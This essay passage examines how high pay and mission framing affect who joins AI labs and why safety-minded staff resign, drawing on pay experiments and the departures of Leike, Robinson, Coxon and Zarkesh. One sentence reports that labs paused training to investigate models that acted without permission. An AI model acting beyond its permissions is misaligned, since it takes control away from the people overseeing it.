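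In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Deserranno found the opposite in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting health promoters, a new job in the villages studied. Since earnings would vary, Deserranno could truthfully tell some villages about the high end of the expected range and others about the low end. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants, but people also took them as a sign that the job did less for the community. Those who most wanted to help others were less likely to apply. This mattered because the most public-spirited recruits stayed longer and did better work.

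The most detailed evidence is from Zambia. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee worked with the government as it recruited for a new job, community health worker, in 48 districts. The recruitment posters emphasised a career in the health service in half the districts and helping the community in the rest. The job was the same everywhere, so any later difference in performance should come from who had applied and been chosen.

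The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, as critics of career incentives would expect, but only among weaker applicants. The selection panels hired the strongest of these applicants, who cared as much about helping others as their counterparts elsewhere. They made 29 per cent more household visits than hires elsewhere, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25 per cent.

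### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when applicants are distinguished from recruits. In Zambia, higher rewards made the average applicant less public-spirited, but not the average recruit. An employer with many applicants per post, as Anthropic has, can still hire well from a less motivated pool if it can identify the people it wants. The Zambian panels did not need to detect motivation, because choosing the most able candidates happened to be enough. That would work for Anthropic only if the most able researchers drawn by its pay also care about safety, and there is no published evidence on whether they do.

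People also infer more from pay when they know little about a job. Ugandan villagers had never met a health promoter, so they used the expected earnings to help guess what the work was for. Mexican applicants were probably more familiar with salaried government jobs, so a wage a third higher was unlikely to make them doubt that the job served the public.

The studies measured motivation differently, too. The Mexican questionnaire was part of the selection exam, so applicants had a reason to exaggerate their public spirit, and perhaps a stronger one where the pay was higher. Deserranno used a game in which people could give away real money. Applicants can claim public spirit on a questionnaire without giving up any money, so I expect such a questionnaire to miss some of the people who came for the wage.

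Finally, the result depends on what motivated people can earn elsewhere. If the most committed candidates are also the most employable, an employer that pays little loses them first, and a raise brings them back. If committed candidates have few other options, they would have applied anyway, and a raise mainly adds people who want the money. Both groups probably exist in AI. A leading researcher who worries about safety has excellent offers from every lab, while a philosophy graduate with the same worries may not.

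### Amodei's reported worry

Anthropic now resembles the high-earnings villages in Uganda more than the Mexican programme, because its pay is high enough to make people wonder what the job is for. Dario Amodei seems to wonder too, since Axios reported in early August 2026 that he worries new people are coming for the money. Axios relied on one unnamed source and did not quote Amodei, so it's unclear whether he meant a handful of recruits or most of them. According to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*, Anthropic has not commented publicly.

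Much of the response was mockery. The headline of Landymore (2026), *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, attributes words to Amodei that nobody has reported him saying. Landymore's argument that a company with such high pay could hardly be surprised is fairer. Landymore also treats Anthropic's plan to list on the stock market as evidence that the mission was never sincere. The villagers in Deserranno's study drew a similar conclusion from high earnings, and a safety-minded researcher who agreed with Landymore might not apply.

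Eastern Eye takes the worry more seriously and connects it with Amodei's refusal to bid against Meta for individual employees. In its account, he has consistently thought that the motives of the people who build AI will affect how it turns out. That position is coherent, and high pay makes the concern more pressing, because a lab that paid badly would not need to ask whether its recruits had come for the money.

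In February 2026, when Anthropic had about 2,500 employees, Amodei said on a podcast that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). By the end of September the company had about 5,300 employees, so more than half of them had joined after he said this, and theory predicts that later recruits to a growing lab will care less about its mission.

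Axios also found that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a public listing. Others feared that AI would soon automate their work and wanted to earn as much as possible first. The second group may well believe what Anthropic says about the speed of AI progress, so they are hard to classify as either believers or opportunists.

### Can an interview detect conviction?

The culture interview is meant to catch people who only want the money, but high salaries also make it worthwhile for candidates to pay for coaching. Bloomberg reports that those who hire coaches spend an average of $4,600. According to The Decoder, current OpenAI and Anthropic employees do some of this coaching anonymously. Aline Lerner, who founded the coaching company Interviewing.io, described it as spending a few thousand dollars to raise your salary by $200,000. With that raise and the average fee,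 coaching pays for itself within a year, on average, if it improves the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points.

Some of this paid coaching is practice at coding, but guides to the culture interview are easy to find. Exponent, which sells interview preparation, tells candidates to expect questions about moral conflicts at work and past decisions they would now make differently. Anthropic gives unsuccessful candidates no feedback, so it is hard for one person to learn what went wrong, but a coach with 50 clients can compare their experiences.

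Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 candidates are able enough to work at Anthropic and 300 of them are committed to its mission. In the interview, 90 per cent of the committed candidates pass and 30 per cent of the others do. Coaching might raise the pass rate of the others to 60 per cent, and higher pay might attract another 1,000 able people who do not care about the mission.

| | Committed candidates who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
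|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool, no coaching | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| Original pool, with coaching | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Larger pool, no coaching | 270 | 510 | 35% |
| Larger pool, with coaching | 270 | 1,020 | 21% |

The interview works as well in the third row as in the first. It raises the committed share from 15 per cent of candidates to 35 per cent of those who pass, but most who pass are still uncommitted. Amodei could therefore be right about the new recruits even if his interviewers have become no worse at their job.

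These pass rates are guesses, and the real interview may screen candidates better than they suggest. A candidate would find it harder to answer an hour of follow-up questions about a moral quandary than to invent one. Some people who would fail may also never apply, because they dislike the idea of the interview. The State of AI quotes Josh Millet, who runs the hiring-test company Criteria Corp, saying that shared values predict who stays and who speaks up even when it hurts them. Millet sells such tests, and even if he is right, an interviewer still has to find out what a candidate's values are.

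A better test would require a sacrifice that people who are pretending would be less willing to make. OpenAI's 2016 offer to Andrew Tulloch was one such test, because it meant a large pay cut. Anthropic may have used another. A former employee recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) that when he got his offer in late 2022, the recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, though he wasn't sure whether the offer depended on his answer.

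For the invented engineer who joined in 2022 on $300,000 in cash and $300,000 in shares a year, such a pledge would leave $100,000 of the shares for her own use. Google's $900,000 would then be much more attractive to someone who wanted to get rich, while someone who had planned to give the money away would lose little. But the pledge works as a test only if people expect to keep it, and Anthropic's careers page now presents donating as optional. The question about the stock falling to zero tests for something similar without requiring anyone to give anything up.

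### What people come to believe after joining

Even with the early screening, employees had different motives. Vendrov joined when about 40 people worked in the office. He remembers a colleague saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, somebody changed the subject.

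Vendrov wrote his account from memory more than three years later, and he warns that it favours emotional moments. Still, the lunch suggests one way a workforce could come to sound more united than it is. People who notice that a remark has fallen flat may not repeat it. Vendrov soon doubted the company's approach to making AI safe, but he found his colleagues' arguments persuasive, could not win against them and told himself to be more open-minded. He might have sounded convinced to someone who interviewed him that December.

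Anthropic puts a lot of effort into keeping its staff in agreement. Amodei estimates he spends a third or more of his time on culture. Every two weeks he talks to the company for an hour about its strategy, the industry and geopolitics, and he usually also answers employees' questions in writing. An employee who had been there for nine months, roughly the median at the time of the listing, could have heard about 19 of these talks. His request that recruits write to the labs they rejected might have a similar effect, because people who set out their reasons for a decision often become more attached to it.

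To separate persuasion from selection, Anthropic would have to survey recruits about their views when they accepted an offer and again a year later, preferably anonymously. It could test the adverts more easily by leaving the mission out of half of them at random, as it had more than 500 open roles in August 2026, according to Fore. It already uses Claude to analyse its hiring data, and it could check whether people who did well in the culture interview stayed longer or gave away more of their shares. That comparison would cover only people it hired, so it could not show how many committed candidates the interview had turned away.

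## When the mission gives people a reason to leave

People hired for their commitment to AI safety may also resign over it. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that a lab which deliberately recruits people worried about extinction will occasionally have employees who act on that worry. Several employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have done so publicly since 2024.

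### Paid partly in purpose

In management research, a psychological contract is what an employee believes her employer has promised her, written or not. Most research on broken promises has dealt with pay and job security, or with loyalty and support. *Violations of principle* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2003) added "ideological currency", meaning that an employer can also reward its staff by serving a cause they believe in. An employee with generous pay and kind managers can still feel cheated if her employer abandons the cause, even though the people it was supposed to help are strangers to her.

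In the example of the hundred researchers, a committed employee who loses faith in a lab that pays the market rate of $1m becomes easier to poach but has no reason to resign. To leave without a better offer, she would have to conclude that the lab is doing harm. If the mission was once worth $300,000 a year to her and working there now bothers her just as much, she will accept any harmless job that pays more than $700,000.

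The theory of ideological contracts gives a reason to doubt an economist's expectation that a large enough raise would keep her, since paying her more does nothing for the people the lab had promised to protect.

*Impact, Interrupted* (Nielsen, Sharma and Goering, 2025) tested part of this theory on a large sample of graduates of an American public university. People who felt that their employer limited the good they could do through their work were more likely to think it was failing to serve its cause. People who thought this also tended to slack off and ignore instructions more. Through these links, feeling limited predicted quitting within a year. The first link was stronger in jobs with a lot of contact with the people who benefit. AI safety researchers rarely meet anyone they are trying to protect, so the effect could be weaker at a lab.

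Some people respond by working harder for the cause. *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and Zhu, 2023) develops the idea that a broken promise of this kind can lead to constructive behaviour, because the employer has not mistreated the employee personally. Something like this may be happening at the labs. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Far fewer have resigned publicly. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, and someone could sign it without thinking that her own employer had broken a promise.

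### Promises and routines at OpenAI

The clearest case of a broken promise is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which it set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team, but the team received about 1 to 2 per cent, according to the newsletter Tech Brew, which cites the New Yorker.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. Later that month Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work.

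Leike's move fits the theory well, but computing power is also an ordinary job amenity. Even a researcher designing video games would be annoyed to receive a tenth of the chips her employer had promised. Leike complained about the company's priorities, so his objection was probably not just about chips, but the shortage gave him a practical reason to leave as well as a moral one.

Other safety researchers left OpenAI around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, but he suspected many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks.

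People who move to a lab with a stronger safety reputation don't always stay long. John Schulman followed Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024, and by the following February he had left for Mira Murati's start-up.

In October 2026, David Robinson criticized how OpenAI worked rather than any one promise. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

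Robinson set out his reasons for resigning in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the passages that TechCrunch quoted. He thought that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what went wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems improved. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, but he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping reactors or aeroplanes safe. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider any, a frustration close to the one Nielsen and colleagues measured.

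OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its security, monitoring and outside testing. His claim about pauses has some support, since Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without permission. But she also reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, so Robinson's complaint about the pace is easy to understand.

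### Science and products at Google DeepMind

Many researchers joined DeepMind to do open-ended science and publish it. In 2025 the lab tightened its internal review of papers and placed a six-month embargo on some of its commercially sensitive work on generative AI. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reports that the changes made it harder to publish studies that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal valuable techniques. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

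The lab also focused more of its work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" but were suddenly building products for Google. By July 2026, DeepMind had moved most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2 to other work within a year. Some went to Gemini, but others stayed in scientific research, working on genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion.

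The biologists in Stern's study gave up about 17 per cent of their pay to work where they could publish. If a researcher had chosen DeepMind at $830,000 over another lab at $1m so that she could publish, the new rules would have taken away what she gave up $170,000 for. She could leave without thinking that anyone at DeepMind had behaved badly.

The staff accounts are more mixed. Three current and two former employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic shares before a stock market listing, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and poor morale. Frustration at falling behind is nearly the opposite of regret that a research lab has become a product company, but different people could have felt each.

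Where people went also casts doubt on the idea that they left to do open science. Three-fifths of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also sell products and keep many of their methods secret. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, fits the idea best. He left after nearly 13 years to found his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

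Zeki's data on specialisms support the same conclusion. Language and multimodal models, the technology behind Gemini, were the speciality of 19.2 per cent of the people who left and 15.6 per cent of those who joined, while DeepMind gained ground in machine learning for science. If the turn to products were driving people out, we would expect scientists to leave and Gemini specialists to stay. Nolan describes the difference in language models as a net loss, but at DeepMind's recent rate of two hires per departure, it would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The lab's change of character probably made older staff more willing to leave, but rivals' money and shares explain at least as much of the departures.

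### Three people who left Anthropic

Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff before 2026. That February, Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, not just AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organisation. His criticism was milder than Leike's, and he did not name a particular promise. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted him among at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI noisily within a week.

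Jacob Coxon was much blunter, writing on 8 September that he had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to State of AI, and he told the Wall Street Journal that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect from competition. Anthropic has always argued that careful people should be among the leaders in AI, and Coxon left because he thought acting on that argument was too dangerous. An employee can leave over the mission in this way even if the company keeps all its promises.

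Unusually, some of Anthropic's leaders responded to Coxon's departure by largely agreeing with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another research leader, said that the more senior AI developers' employees were, the more worried they tended to be. Both men stayed at the company. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that Dario Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

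paddo, a blogger, thinks this agreement cost Amodei nothing, because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable and Amodei's own plan involved no halt to training. That is a reasonable criticism of the plan. As a way of keeping staff, though, agreeing was probably shrewd. An employee who shares Coxon's fears can remain at Anthropic without feeling that her managers deny them.

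Shaya Zarkesh gave the fullest account of losing faith in Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, went on to lead a team that built internal research tools, and quit around late August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Zarkesh describes a gradual change at Anthropic. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause by itself under certain conditions. Each step made sense to people who believed that a less careful company would otherwise lead, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it had become to justify any decision that might put Anthropic behind. Besley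 and Ghatak called this mission drift, except that in his account the mission itself was the reason for the drift.

He believes his former employer selects altruistic people, and he praises it for delaying its next large training run and moving researchers to safety work. He says his doubts grew much firmer in the three months after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs and elsewhere. His letter is therefore a better guide to what he thinks now than to how he weighed the decision in August.

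Zarkesh also explains why more people might not leave. Those who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work could be doing harm, and their clever, well-meaning colleagues share the same biases. If he is right, a strong mission can keep people at a lab even after they have good reason to doubt it, and low attrition would be poor evidence that the lab is keeping to its mission.

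### Whether to stay

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave their companies. He addressed his open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of getting the next model ready to ship. He rejected the claim that any one company or country had to win because the others could not be trusted.

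Bengio admitted that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has a stake in whether they leave, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it lacked time and "people like you". But he also said he had once ignored the risks of his own research because he loved the work, a pressure much like the one Zarkesh describes.

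The disagreement depends partly on who would replace the people who left. Suppose five of the 20 committed researchers at the invented lab with 40 posts took Bengio's advice. The lab already pays the market rate, so for the same money it could hire five equally able people who don't care about the mission. Its research would continue at the same pace, but the committed share of its staff would fall from 50 to 37.5 per cent. Someone who thinks committed staff make a lab safer would call that a loss. Bengio would answer that they have little influence on the race from inside, and that five more people could achieve a lot at a small organisation like his.

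### What resignations can and can't reveal

Public resignations are good evidence that some people leave on principle, especially when they give up money to do it, but they are almost no help in estimating how many do. If Anthropic lost staff at 4 per cent a year, the rate estimated for its technical staff in 2025, a little over 100 people would have left in the first nine months of 2026. Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh would be three of them. The rest may have left on principle without saying so, or for other reasons.

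The attention a resignation gets also doesn't show how many people are leaving. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's, according to paddo. The warnings were similar, and paddo attributes most of the difference to the senior people who confirmed what Coxon had said.

People also choose whether to give a reason in public. Principle is a more flattering reason than tiredness or a dispute with a manager, so some leavers may exaggerate it. Others have reason to say nothing because they want references or hope to work at another lab. Until 2024 OpenAI asked leavers to sign agreements not to criticise it, and it could cancel the vested shares of those who refused. More people therefore probably left OpenAI unhappy in those years than its public critics suggest.

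Where people go after leaving a lab affects the statistics. Someone who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic because they consider it safer counts as one of Anthropic's hires, while someone who gives up on the industry can only count as one of its losses. AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon did both within months, moving from OpenAI to Anthropic and then deciding to leave the industry.

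| Leaver | Effect on two-year retention | Effect on moves between labs |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI kept him | One move from OpenAI to Anthropic |
| Coxon | OpenAI kept him, Anthropic lost him | One move from OpenAI to Anthropic |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic lost him, about two months short | None |

These three cases make OpenAI look better than Anthropic in the retention figures. The figures for moves between labs leave out people who quit the industry, which makes Anthropic look better. The ratio of eight moves to Anthropic for every one to OpenAI could therefore stay the same even if many disillusioned staff were leaving Anthropic.

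### Can the rich afford principles?

Rising share prices make leaving on principle both easier and more expensive. Zarkesh's grant is not public, but a hypothetical case illustrates the sums. Suppose an engineer received $1m of shares in August 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5bn, with monthly vesting over four years, and left after one year. At the November listing price, ignoring dilution, she would have kept about $6m and lost about $18m. With $6m she could probably afford never to work again, so she might not much mind losing the rest.

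If wealth makes employees willing to give up more pay for a mission they believe in, it should also raise the pay they need to keep working for one they think is harmful. By making employees richer, Anthropic's rising share price may therefore have made those who doubt its mission quicker to leave.

Coxon's case shows that people can leave over the mission without large Anthropic holdings. He quit two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Reports of his time at Anthropic range from about six weeks to four months. He gave up the whole grant and a very well-paid career, which is stronger evidence of conviction than moving to another well-paying lab. But he had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI, and he may have had savings or shares from there.

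An altruist who thinks Anthropic is making the world more dangerous could still put off resigning until her shares vest, so that she can give the money to people working on the problem elsewhere. Her colleagues would see a committed employee who had turned down every other offer, and people reading the retention figures would credit the mission with keeping her.
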